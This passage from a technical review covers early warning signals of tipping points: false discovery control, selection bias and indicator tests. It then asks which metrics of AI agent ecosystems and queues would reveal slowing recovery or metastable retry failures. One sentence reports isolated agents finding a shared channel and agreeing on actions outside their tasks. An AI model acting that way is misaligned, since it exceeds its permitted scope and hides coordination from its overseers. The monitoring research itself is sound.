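The corrections above apply to a single analysis, but an operator may repeat the analysis every day. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that, in this setting, a long average wait before the first false alarm does not keep the false discovery rate low. A procedure may take 10,000 readings on average to raise its first false alarm, but if the system never changes and the operator stops at the first alarm, every discovery is false and the false discovery rate is 100 per cent.

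They propose allowing the error to grow with the expected length of monitoring. In one version of their method, each stream has a score M, which every new reading updates:

M(new) = (M(old) + 1) × L

For each reading, L is its probability if the stream has changed, divided by its probability if the stream has not. Suppose an operator watches K streams for at most H readings and accepts an error rate q. A Bonferroni-style rule flags a stream when its score reaches KH/q. A Benjamini-Hochberg version lowers the threshold to KH/(qr) when r streams reach that lower threshold.

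For 200 streams, 365 daily readings and an error rate of 5 per cent, the Bonferroni threshold for a stream's score is 1.46 million. If a change raises a stream's average by half a standard deviation, the logarithm of its score grows by about 0.125 per day. Detection then takes roughly 114 days, compared with 71 for someone watching only that stream, so screening the other 199 delays detection by about six weeks. If ten streams change together, detection takes about 95 days with the Benjamini-Hochberg version. These estimates assume a sudden shift in the average. A gradual loss of stability would provide less evidence at first.

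Stricter rules limit the ordinary false discovery rate whenever the operator stops. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) points out that these rules can be very slow to detect a late change because their thresholds rise over time. In an example by Dandapanthula and Ramdas, a shift of the same size that occurs at reading 1,000 could take about 110 additional readings to detect. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (2013) extends Benjamini-Hochberg to data that arrive gradually. It also limits the false nondiscovery rate, the expected share of negative results that are wrong.

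### The limits of a single record

Even one test of one indicator can have little power. Boettiger and Hastings fitted two models to each of three records, one with constant stability and one in which stability declines steadily towards a fold. They simulated 500 records from each fitted model and used them to compare the trend in variance with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the model with declining stability fits. The table shows the share of approaching transitions that each indicator detected when 5 per cent of stable records gave a false alarm.

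| Record | Readings | Trend in variance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, the trend in variance did no better than chance, raising alarms about equally often for stable and declining systems. These are best-case results because the simulated transitions had exactly the form that the indicators assume. The 100 per cent for the ice core shows that the two fitted models are easy to tell apart, but it does not show that the climate passed a fold.

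### Studying only known collapses

Researchers often test warning signals on records they chose because a collapse followed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings compare this to a prosecutor who shows that few innocent people would match the evidence and concludes that a matching defendant must be guilty. In a large city, several innocent people may match. Similarly, a collapse by chance may be unlikely in any one system, but a search through many historical records will find some.

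Researchers simulated populations under constant conditions, with no approaching threshold. A population died out if random births and deaths carried it below a critical size, which happened in 266 simulations. In those simulations, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more strongly before the population died out than they did across all the simulations.

This happens because a population pulled back towards its resting size can reach the critical size only through a rapid run of losses. The last readings are then far from the average and similar to each other, which raises both statistics even though recovery has not slowed.

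Boettiger and Hastings count these alarms as false even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still likely to recover when the alarm sounded. Cutting off the final readings does not reliably solve the problem, because nobody knows exactly where the run that led to collapse began. Using their model-based method, they found no approaching threshold in any of the 266 cases, though they caution that the bias can affect this method too.

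The published literature may contain a similar bias. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions* surveys papers from 2014 to 2017 and finds that most reported significant signals before known events and few reported negative results. Replicated experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers can count every replicate, including those that do not collapse.

### A test on nine lakes

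O'Brien and colleagues evaluated plankton data from nine lakes, using 44 series that preceded a critical transition and 242 that did not. They classified a change as a critical transition only if plankton density jumped over time, also jumped in response to a small environmental change, and clustered around two levels. Four groups of plankton, each in a different lake, met these conditions.

Indicators that combined several series did best when the researchers used expanding windows, which keep all earlier readings as new ones arrive. With this method, the indicators correctly classified 59 per cent of monthly series and 71 per cent of yearly series. The 95 per cent intervals, 38 to 77 and 47 to 87 per cent, both include the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Single-series indicators in moving windows correctly classified only 29 per cent of yearly series.

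The overall rates hide large differences in the types of error. The table compares the most consistent indicator, based on the first autocorrelation factor, with two versions of EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated transitions.

| Method, monthly data | Transitions detected | False alarms in other series |
|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation factor | 62% | 51% |
| EWSNet, original units | 92% | 80% |
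| EWSNet, rescaled data | 12% | 23% |

Rescaling the data turned EWSNet from a method that almost always raised an alarm into one that seldom did.

These results are too favourable in one respect, because O'Brien and colleagues tried 16 combinations of detrending and seasonal adjustment and kept those that worked best on the lakes with transitions. Trying all 16 on each of 200 indicators would give 3,200 chances of finding a signal.

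The evaluation may be too harsh in other respects. It counted a missing signal in any single genus as an error, although some genera may not contribute to the slow direction. For moving windows, it compared τ with values from shuffled series, which probably made false alarms more common.

### Skill at a stated horizon

A forecast that a system will tip "eventually" can never be proved wrong, so measuring skill requires a deadline. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) ask whether a system will tip within a fixed time after the forecast. They estimate the recovery rate and fit a straight line to its square, because near a fold the square falls in proportion to the distance to the fold. They then extend the line to the deadline and forecast a transition if it ends below a chosen alarm level.

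Changing the alarm level changes both the share of transitions detected and the share of false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other. The area under it is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0.5 for guessing.

In the simplest test, the control parameter crossed the threshold in about half of the simulations and stopped short of it in the rest. Forecasts were good when made close to the transition with a short deadline, but their skill fell quickly when they were made earlier or the deadline was longer.

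It was lower still when the control parameter rose towards the threshold and then retreated, sometimes without crossing it. In one such case, recovery did slow, but the extended line predicted a transition that never happened. Surrogates cannot prevent this kind of false alarm, because the decline in stability was real.

### When transitions are rare

Even a method with good error rates gives mostly false alarms if transitions are rare. Suppose a transition follows 1 per cent of monitoring periods, and a method detects 80 per cent of transitions and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other periods. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 precede a transition, and 80 of these give an alarm. The other 9,900 give 495 false alarms. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14 per cent, are true.

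The best lake indicator had a true positive rate of 62 per cent and a false positive rate of 51 per cent. At those rates, only 1.2 per cent of alarms would be true, so an alarm would barely raise the original estimate of 1 per cent.

A stricter alarm level produces fewer false alarms but also detects fewer transitions. If the test statistic follows a bell curve, lowering the false alarm rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent reduces detection from 80 to about 46 per cent. Nearly half of all alarms are then true, but the method misses more than half of the transitions. Repeated alarms from overlapping windows do not solve the problem, because they largely repeat the same evidence.

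Whether 14 per cent is good enough depends on the costs and benefits of acting on a signal, which Guttal and colleagues recommend weighing. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, responding to 100 alarms costs 100 and prevents losses of about 280. If the precaution costs 5, responding costs 500, which is more than the losses it prevents.

### A few metrics or all of them?

Pre-registration means fixing the metrics, indicators and alarm levels before looking at the data. An analyst who chooses five tests from theory can allow a false alarm rate of 1 per cent for each. A signal of three standard errors then has a 75 per cent chance of being detected, compared with 32 per cent under a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests.

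Pre-registration helps only if the chosen metrics show the slowing. If only one of the 200 tests contains a signal, pre-registration does better than screening with Bonferroni when the chance of choosing that test is above about 42 per cent. If 20 independent tests contain signals, screening will almost certainly find at least one of them, while five tests chosen at random would miss all 20 more than half the time. The case for pre-registration therefore depends on a theory that can identify good observables, as the edge state did for the deep Atlantic in the ocean model Veros.

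The choice must also cover how to process the data. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* reports an experiment in which researchers calculated nine statistics. They used a main window of 15 days, based on the schedule of temperature increases. When they checked the results with windows of six and 30 days, the 30-day windows often gave trends in the opposite direction. Someone who chose the window after seeing the results could have reported either trend.

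Researchers can also choose which groups to report. Roque, Menezes and colleagues (2018), in *Warning signals of biodiversity collapse across gradients of tropical forest loss*, analysed seven data sets on tropical animals. Overall, variability did not rise significantly before the threshold of forest loss (p = 0.19), but it did for Atlantic Forest amphibians and for Amazonian mammals and birds. A paper on those two data sets alone would have seemed to show that rising variability gives early warning. Roque and colleagues suspect that selective reporting affects most studies in the field. They suggest filtering out metrics that do not respond clearly to forest loss before looking for warning signals.

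If theory gives little guidance, an analyst can screen many metrics on one data set and test the best few on another. This avoids the selection bias found in gene studies, but it requires a second record from a similar system. Splitting one record in half is a poor substitute because it reduces a signal of three standard errors to about two and lowers the chance of detecting it with five tests from 75 to 42 per cent. The earlier half may also contain little slowing, because most of the rise in variance comes near the threshold.

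Records from quiet periods are much easier to obtain than records of transitions. Running the complete procedure on them, including the choice of metrics, gives a direct estimate of how often it raises a false alarm, even if nobody has yet observed a transition.

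## Which metrics of AI agent ecosystems would show slowing down?

An agent ecosystem consists of many AI agents, run by different parties, that interact through messages, tools and markets. Nobody has published a measurement of critical slowing down in a deployed ecosystem, so arguments for any metric rely on theory, simulations and comparisons with other systems.

### What would have to be true

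Slowing down can appear only if the ecosystem has a stable operating state, a feedback restores this state after a disturbance, and that feedback gradually weakens.

Congestion could meet these conditions. A platform with spare capacity clears any backlog, but agents that get no answer in time resend their requests, which adds work when capacity is already short. A backlog takes longer to clear as demand grows or agents retry sooner.

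Copying between agents could also cause slowing down. When agents judge options independently, a chance swing towards one option soon fades. The more weight they give to other agents' choices, the longer swings last, and with enough weight a swing can sustain itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes such feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another among its main risk factors.

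*Critical Mass* (Jenkins) models a third possibility, that corrupted behaviour spreads between agents like a disease. Outbreaks should last longer near the threshold, as they did in the West Nile simulations, but to measure this an observer would need to know which agents are compromised.

Some agent populations may have no stable state. According to *Machine Spirits* (2026), simulated markets with a mix of language models can fluctuate widely without any outside shock. In other populations, behaviour may drift. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows and tracked an index of 12 stability measures, which showed detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. The index compares current behaviour with the first 20 interactions, so it measures how much the agents' behaviour has changed, not how quickly it recovers.

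Other failures do not develop gradually. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. If a provider releases a faulty model update overnight, thousands of agents can fail together the next morning, with no sign of slower recovery in the previous day's data.

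### Eight candidates

No experiment has tested the verdicts in this table. They are inferences from the theory of the slow direction.

| Metric | State it reflects | Likely overlap with the slow direction | What hides the signal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message rate | Demand plus repeated requests | Small until retries are common | Daily cycle, growth, noise in counts | Weak |
| Backlog | Unfinished work | Large for congestion | Automatic scaling, limits on queue length | Best for congestion |
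| Latency | Waiting time plus computing time | Large if waiting dominates | Automatic scaling, variation in computing time | Good if it measures waiting alone |
| Error rate | Requests that fail | Small until queues overflow | Errors with other causes, low counts | Usually too late |
| Retry share | Extra work caused by delay | Moderate to large for congestion | Agents that repeat steps for other reasons | Useful alongside backlog |
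| Spending | Total work that agents pay for | Small | Price changes, budget limits | Weak |
| Prices | Balance of supply and demand | Uncertain | Trading on predictable recovery | Weak alone |
| Agreement among agents | How choices divide between options | Large for copying | Shared models, near-total consensus | Best for copying, if tracked over time |

### Levels and rates

A backlog is a level that rises with each new request and falls with each completed one, so it retains the effect of past disturbances. Messages and completed requests per minute are rates. Over a long period, completions have to match arrivals, so the completion rate mainly reflects demand, however slowly the backlog clears. The velocity of the rolling ball gave no warning for a similar reason.

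Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission* notes that the theory of warning signals assumes the number of infected people is known, but the available data are often case reports. Southall, Tildesley and Dyson (2020), in *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data*, still found signals in counts of new cases. A rate can carry the signal if it depends on the level, as new infections depend on the number of infected people. Retries may therefore be informative, since a longer backlog causes more of them.

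Latency follows the backlog, since a request's waiting time is roughly the work ahead of it divided by the platform's processing speed. But the time a language model takes to generate an answer also varies, and this variation can obscure the waiting time. The latency record may also omit requests that time out, which would remove the longest waits just as recovery slows.

Overload causes errors only once a queue overflows or a time limit passes, and agents also fail for many unrelated reasons. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a study of 1,600 recorded runs in seven multi-agent frameworks, with failure rates between 41 and 87 per cent. The most common fault, at 15.7 per cent, was an agent repeating a step. A platform should count a request as a retry only if it follows a time-out, so that the retry share excludes such repetition.

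All of these influences affect spending, which follows demand but can also rise because agents have become less efficient. In Rath's simulation, drifting workflows used 52 per cent more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

### When a controller holds the metric steady

Many platforms add servers automatically when waiting times rise. Suppose that x is the deviation of the required capacity from normal, and u is the extra capacity that the controller has added:

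dx = −λx dt + dW

du/dt = 10(x − u)

Users notice only the shortfall, x − u. The covariance equation gives the following variances as the recovery rate λ falls:

| Recovery rate λ | Required capacity, x | Shortfall, x − u | Controller's effort, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.049 | 2.45 |

The variance of the shortfall rises by only 18 per cent, so a latency metric based on it would give almost no warning. The variance of the controller's effort rises almost twelvefold. An operator should therefore record how many servers are running as well as how long users wait. The server count gives warning only while the controller can still add servers. Once the controller reaches its limit, its effort stops changing and the shortfall grows.

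Hive temperature is a real example of a controlled metric, because honey bees keep it near 35 °C in summer. Earlier researchers had proposed using it to anticipate colony collapse. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested this on ten hives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with parasitic mites and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment. In several hives, the temperature stayed stable from August to October while the colony shrank.

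The next table shows how well trends in each statistic separated the two groups, as the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing).

| Statistic | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With five hives in each group and one score per hive, chance alone would give such results a standard deviation of about 0.19, so even the 0.66 is weak evidence. Control is also only one possible explanation. In simulations of an uncontrolled colony, Proverbio and colleagues found no lasting significant signal in a year of data and needed about 1,600 days to detect one. They recommend measuring the colony's strength directly. The hive study did not record how hard the bees worked to keep the hive warm, so we can't tell from it whether effort would have given a better warning.

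### The noise floor of counts

Messages, errors and payments are measured as counts. If events occur independently at a constant rate, the variance of the count equals its mean. Slow fluctuations in the rate raise the variance above the mean.

Suppose that the underlying rate fluctuates with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and that slowing down then multiplies the variance of these fluctuations by five:

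| Average count per minute | Noise floor | Total variance before | Total variance after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.04 | 4.20 | 4% |
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 225 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 260,000 | 1,260,000 | 385% |

Slowing that is obvious in a count of 10,000 is undetectable in a count of four. This is another disadvantage of error counts, because serious errors are usually rare. The noise floor also lowers the measured autocorrelation, because the noise is independent from one minute to the next.

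Counting events by the hour instead of by the minute multiplies the average count by 60 and makes the noise floor relatively smaller. This helps only if the slow fluctuations last longer than an hour, and it leaves fewer readings. The noise floor also rises with traffic, so analysts should compare the variance with the mean before treating a rise in variance as a warning.

### Agreement among agents

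In a small model of copying, 1,000 agents each choose option A or B and reconsider once per unit of time on average. A counts as +1 and B as −1, and c is how strongly agents follow the current average. Near an even split, the average recovers at the rate 1 − c, and its variance is 1/(1,000(1 − c)).

As c rises from 0 to 0.9, the variance of the average grows tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, and its lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. But the correlation between any two agents rises only from 0 to 0.009, which is too small to detect in a short record. Copying is therefore easier to see in the share of agents choosing A than in comparisons of individual agents.

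Shared models produce the opposite pattern, in which agents agree strongly but need not recover slowly. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) reports an experiment with 11 agents in the minority game, where each player picks one of two options and the less popular side wins. The correlation between the choices of two frontier models was 0.22 to 0.25, while among the other agents it was at most 0.02. Volatility, which is 1 for random choices, rose from 0.89 with one frontier agent to 1.60 with six. A correlation of 0.25 among six of the 11 agents would by itself give a volatility of about 1.7. The variance of total demand can therefore rise when users upgrade to similar models, even if no threshold is nearby.

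The correlation can be much higher. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a prediction market in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, implying an average correlation of about 0.7. But agents may copy each other less than people do. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information.

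Near-total consensus creates a different problem. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had pairs of agents repeatedly choose a name and rewarded them for matching. Populations of 24 settled on a single name. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. The share of these agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the population, depending on the language model and on which name was established.

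A population that has settled on a name hardly fluctuates. With one of the models, agents that remembered two successful uses of the stronger name chose it again 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 98.9 per cent for the weaker name. Deviations were about ten times as common with the weaker name, but still rare. Agreement could be a silent variable here because almost nothing disturbs it. The experiments measured where the threshold lies, but not how recovery changes as the population approaches it.

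High agreement also does not show how stable a convention is. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that in large populations of one model, a committed minority of 3 per cent could replace one convention with another, while the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. Some conventions that resisted a direct challenge were replaced in two steps, through an intermediate convention. The same consensus can therefore be close to one threshold and far from another. In either case, if the committed agents all arrive at once, there may be no time for a warning.

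### Prices

Trading should tend to remove gradual recovery from prices wherever AI agents can buy and resell, as in financial markets. Services such as meals or repairs are harder to resell for a profit, but businesses may change their prices too rarely to provide useful data.

Variance is a particularly poor guide to herding. In the simplest model of *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), each price change equals β times the direction of the previous change, plus news. A positive β represents herding, and a negative β represents arbitrage, which pushes prices back. Volatility depends on the size of β but not its sign, so herding and arbitrage of equal strength produce the same volatility. If β is as large as the typical news, periods of stress last 6.3 time steps on average under herding and 1.2 under arbitrage. The lag-1 autocorrelation of price changes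 is about 0.58 under herding and −0.58 under arbitrage.

The same model suggests that prices would become more persistent if market makers slowly withdrew, because these traders, who earn money by always offering to buy and sell, counteract herding. But more AI trading does not have to weaken recovery. In the simulations of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices stayed closer to fair value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

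### The closest thing to a measurement

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for slowing down in a simulated community of language-model agents. The agents work in shared factories, exchange messages, and can give resources to one another or attack one another. Each needs a daily ration to survive, and the community can raise new members. The researchers instructed half of the agents to disregard one value, such as benevolence. They used the average daily change in population at each size to estimate a stable size and an unstable one, below which the community tends to collapse.

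| Value removed from half the agents | Distance between stable and unstable size | Lag-1 autocorrelation of population size |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The autocorrelation is higher where the distance is smaller, as the theory predicts. Four values would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. Population size was also a good choice of metric, because it is a level and it is the quantity that collapses.

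These results call for caution because the study compares separate communities instead of following one towards a threshold. The runs also started with 3 to 33 agents, so some of the autocorrelation probably comes from communities growing or shrinking towards their resting size. Nor do the results fit a simple exponential recovery. In the community with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.958, such a recovery would still leave about two thirds of a deviation after nine days, but the autocorrelation had turned negative by about then.

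Comparable data from deployed systems are missing. None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* records coordination between firms in a live market, and Meiklejohn notes that the field still lacks data sets that follow failures over time. Reports from live platforms suggest that change can be fast. Flint and colleagues mention agents that were meant to run in isolation but found a shared channel, developed conventions within hours and agreed within days on a course of action outside their tasks. Two days of hourly readings would give only 48 values, too few to fill one window of 50.

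### Choosing metrics for one marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which agents acting for customers look for a restaurant or a contractor, and agents acting for businesses make offers. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The agents have only five actions: searching, sending a text message, proposing an order, paying and receiving messages.

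The agents in these experiments do not learn from earlier purchases, so slowing down over repeated trading could not appear. Customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave fast responders a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. Businesses would therefore have a strong reason to keep their response times short, which would make latency a controlled metric. When a search returned 100 results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Outcomes can therefore worsen as a market grows, even if the market does not recover more slowly from disturbances.

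Imagine a live market with the same five actions, in which agents return every day. The platform adds servers automatically and shows how often other agents have chosen each business. Customers' agents send 1,200 enquiries per minute and usually wait half a minute for a reply, so about 600 enquiries are unanswered at any moment. They make 100 payments per minute, a fifth of them to the leading business. Four metrics would cover congestion and copying:

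- the number of unanswered enquiries, read every minute
- the number of servers running, read every minute
- the share of enquiries that repeat one that has timed out, read every minute
- the leading business's share of payments, read every hour

How often to read each metric depends on its noise floor, the variation that chance alone produces. For 600 unanswered enquiries, chance produces a standard deviation of about 24, or 4 per cent, so readings taken every minute can reveal moderate fluctuations. The leading business receives an average of only 20 payments per minute, with chance variation of 20 per cent. Over an hour it receives 1,200, and chance variation falls to 2.6 per cent.

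The message rate and total spending are worth keeping as records of demand, but not as warning signals. Errors would appear too late to give warning, and menu prices would probably change too rarely. Testing only the autocorrelation of the four chosen metrics keeps the Bonferroni significance threshold at 1.25 per cent per test.

The operator can also write down in advance which metrics each mechanism should slow. Congestion should make the unanswered enquiries or the number of servers recover more slowly, and probably the retry share too, while the leading business's share of payments recovers as fast as before. Copying should slow the recovery of the leading business's share but not of the other metrics.

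## How can heavy load be told apart from loss of recovery?

If the number of unanswered enquiries in the marketplace starts to return to normal more slowly after disturbances, the platform may be nearing a tipping point, or it may just be busy. Any queue recovers slowly when demand is close to capacity, even if it has no other state to tip into.

### A queue that slows without tipping

The simplest model of a queue has one server. Requests arrive at random at a constant average rate, and the server completes m of them per second on average while it has work. Utilisation, r, is the arrival rate divided by m. Dieker and Warren (2008), in *Series Jackson Networks and Non-Crossing Probabilities*, give the relaxation time, which is the time scale on which the queue returns to its usual behaviour:

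1/(m(1 − √r)²)

For a server that completes 100 requests per second, the theory gives these values:

| Utilisation | Average number of requests present | Variance of that number | Relaxation time | Autocorrelation over one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 0.12 s | 0.00 |
| 80% | 4 | 20 | 0.90 s | 0.12 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 3.8 s | 0.52 |
| 95% | 19 | 380 | 15.6 s | 0.83 |

Between the first and last rows, average latency rises from 0.02 to 0.2 seconds and its variance grows a hundredfold. The queue still has a single resting state at any utilisation below 100 per cent, and all the figures fall again when the load does. An analyst who saw only the rising latency and variance, however, would probably suspect critical slowing down.

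The time a queue takes to recover, called its relaxation time, is more sensitive to load than its length is. According to *Stochastic Properties of Waiting Lines* (1955), when the load r is near full use, the average length grows in proportion to 1/(1 − r), while the relaxation time grows in proportion to 1/(1 − r)².

The theory also limits how much autocorrelation such a queue can produce. Keilson proves in *Covariance and Relaxation Time in Finite Markov Chains* that in a reversible system, the autocorrelation of any metric that depends only on the current state is at most exp(−t/T) over a time t, where T is the relaxation time. For the queue at 95 per cent, the limit over one second is 0.94. A higher value must have another source, such as drifting demand.

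The utilisation at which recovery starts to slow depends on the number of servers. *Finite-Time Behavior of the Erlang-C Model* (Nguyen, Varma and Maguluri, 2025) shows that a queue with n identical servers recovers within about one service time until the load passes roughly n − √n servers' worth of work. That is 90 per cent of capacity with 100 servers and 99 per cent with 10,000. Dieker and Warren prove that if requests pass through several single-server queues in a row, the bottleneck alone sets the relaxation time.

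### Overload that outlasts its cause

Ordinary overload ends soon after demand falls. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger overloads the system and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced this framework in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* to explain outages that engineers had treated as unrelated.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates loss of recovery with a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600. Requests time out, clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, which is still less than the load.

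A lost cache can have a similar effect. A database that can answer 300 requests per second can support 3,000 if a cache answers nine tenths of them. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. These included at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Load spikes helped to trigger about 35 per cent, and engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations, helped to trigger about 45 per cent. The outages lasted from ten minutes to three days, and in over 55 per cent of cases engineers had to reduce the load directly. Because the researchers looked for signs such as retries and load reduction, their counts do not show how common metastable failures are among all outages. They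 also did not examine whether recovery had slowed before the failures.

AI agents can create the same feedback. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes agents that all retry after the same fixed delay when a model provider fails. Each wave of retries uses up the provider's rate limit, so the service can't recover.

### Which quantity loses its restoring force?

A small model shows how retries add to the slowing caused by load. Let x be the backlog of unanswered requests. The server completes 100x/(1 + x) requests per second, which gives the same average backlog as the simple queue. Clients send λ fresh requests per second, each of which they may resend up to three times. Suppose the share that times out is (x/50)², so that every request times out once the backlog reaches 50. Then, up to that point,

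dx/dt = λ(1 + 3(x/50)²) − 100x/(1 + x)

One more request in the backlog raises completions by 100/(1 + x)² per second, which moves the backlog back towards its resting value. It also raises retries by 0.0024λx per second, which moves it away. The recovery rate is the increase in completions minus the increase in retries.

| Fresh requests per second | Recovery rate without retries | Recovery rate with retries | Resting backlog with retries | Backlog beyond which it keeps growing |
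|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 24.8 | 1.0 | 28 |
| 70 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 17 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 11 |
| 82.5 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 8.1 |

The backlog loses its restoring force at 82.7 fresh requests per second, where its resting value meets the unstable point in a fold, although the server could handle almost 100 without retries. After the fold, the backlog grows until every request times out. The load is then four times the fresh demand, and the queue fills to its limit. The queue clears only if fresh demand falls below about 25 requests per second. Between about 25 and 82.7, the healthy and failed states are both stable.

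Most of the slowing between the first and third rows comes from load and would occur without retries. At 50 fresh requests per second, retries hardly affect recovery from small disturbances, but a burst of 30 extra requests would still cause a lasting failure. A system can therefore have a metastable failure without showing any slowing.

The model also describes only averages and leaves out random variation. In the simple queue at 80 per cent utilisation, chance alone pushes the backlog above 11 about 7 per cent of the time, so a real server with these retries would probably fail well before the fold.

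*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) includes this randomness. Its model tracks how many requests are in the queue and how many are waiting for a retry, and calculates the rate of every possible change. In its example, a server that can complete 10 requests per second receives 9.5, and clients time out after nine seconds and retry three times. Ten minutes after a 200-second spike to 20 requests per second, the simulated queue was still full. The expected time to recover from a full queue rose sharply once the queue could hold more than about 75 requests. Limiting arrivals to eight per second let the system recover quickly.

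They also relate metastable behaviour to the eigenvalues of the matrix of transition rates. An eigenvalue near zero can mean the system rarely switches between its healthy and failed states. This differs from slow recovery within the healthy state, which the fluctuations of a working system can reveal.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the feedback to interactions between components that would be stable on their own, so monitoring each component separately could miss the problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulators and emulators to predict when a service is vulnerable.

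### Comparing recovery at the same load

Suppose fresh demand in the retry model stays at 80 requests per second while clients become less patient. If every request times out at a backlog of 40 instead of 50, the recovery rate falls from 2.4 to 0.8, and at 39 the healthy state disappears. In a simple queue, the recovery rate would not change, because the load is constant. An operator can therefore compare recovery in periods with the same load, for example Tuesday mornings in March and in June.

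Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, made this comparison under controlled conditions with simulated AI agents. They used vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users at once. It caches intermediate results for text it has already processed, so the next step of an agent's session only requires processing the new text. If too many sessions compete for the cache, the server has to process each session's entire history again.

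In each of 12 pairs, both runs received identical sessions at about 70 per cent of the server's capacity, and one run also received additional sessions for five minutes. In nine pairs, only the run with this burst stayed degraded until the end, more than an hour later. The cache then supplied about a tenth of the text instead of 95 per cent. In two pairs both runs degraded, and in one pair neither did. When the researchers switched the cache off and adjusted the load to the resulting lower capacity, the backlog shrank again after the burst.

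This experiment shows that the same demand can lead to two lasting outcomes, but it did not test whether recovery slows before a failure. Two runs collapsed without a burst after 25 to 30 minutes, and their records before the collapse would be a good place to look for this slowing.

In a live system, matching is less reliable because two periods with the same number of requests can still differ, for example in capacity or in the backlog left by an earlier peak. The operator should also match on fresh demand, not total requests. Matching on total requests would pair a period of many retries with one of high demand, which would hide the feedback.

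Load can also be hard to measure correctly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, simulated clients that gave up on a request after two minutes and retried up to three times. Retries raised the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity. When the engine cancelled the abandoned requests, its standard token counter missed a third to half of the prompt text the engine had processed, because the counter records a prompt only when the first word of the answer appears.

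### Modelling the metric given its load

Exact matches may be rare, so an analyst can instead predict the metric from the load and study the residuals, the differences between the measured and predicted values. This uses all the data, but subtracting the expected value does not remove the load's effect on variance and autocorrelation. In the simple queue, the expected backlog is 1 at 50 per cent utilisation and 19 at 95 per cent. Subtracting these averages leaves the variances at 2 and 380 and the autocorrelations unchanged.

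The model therefore has to predict the variance and autocorrelation at each load, as well as the average. The analyst can use a reference period to estimate how each depends on load, then check whether the autocorrelation later exceeds the value expected for the current load. For the queue in the table, an autocorrelation of 0.83 would be normal at 95 per cent utilisation but would need explaining at 80 per cent.

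This test assumes that the model includes everything outside the system that affects the metric. If tasks slowly get longer and the model omits their length, the residuals will drift and their autocorrelation will rise without any loss of recovery. The model's predictions are also unreliable at loads above those in the reference period, where a warning matters most.

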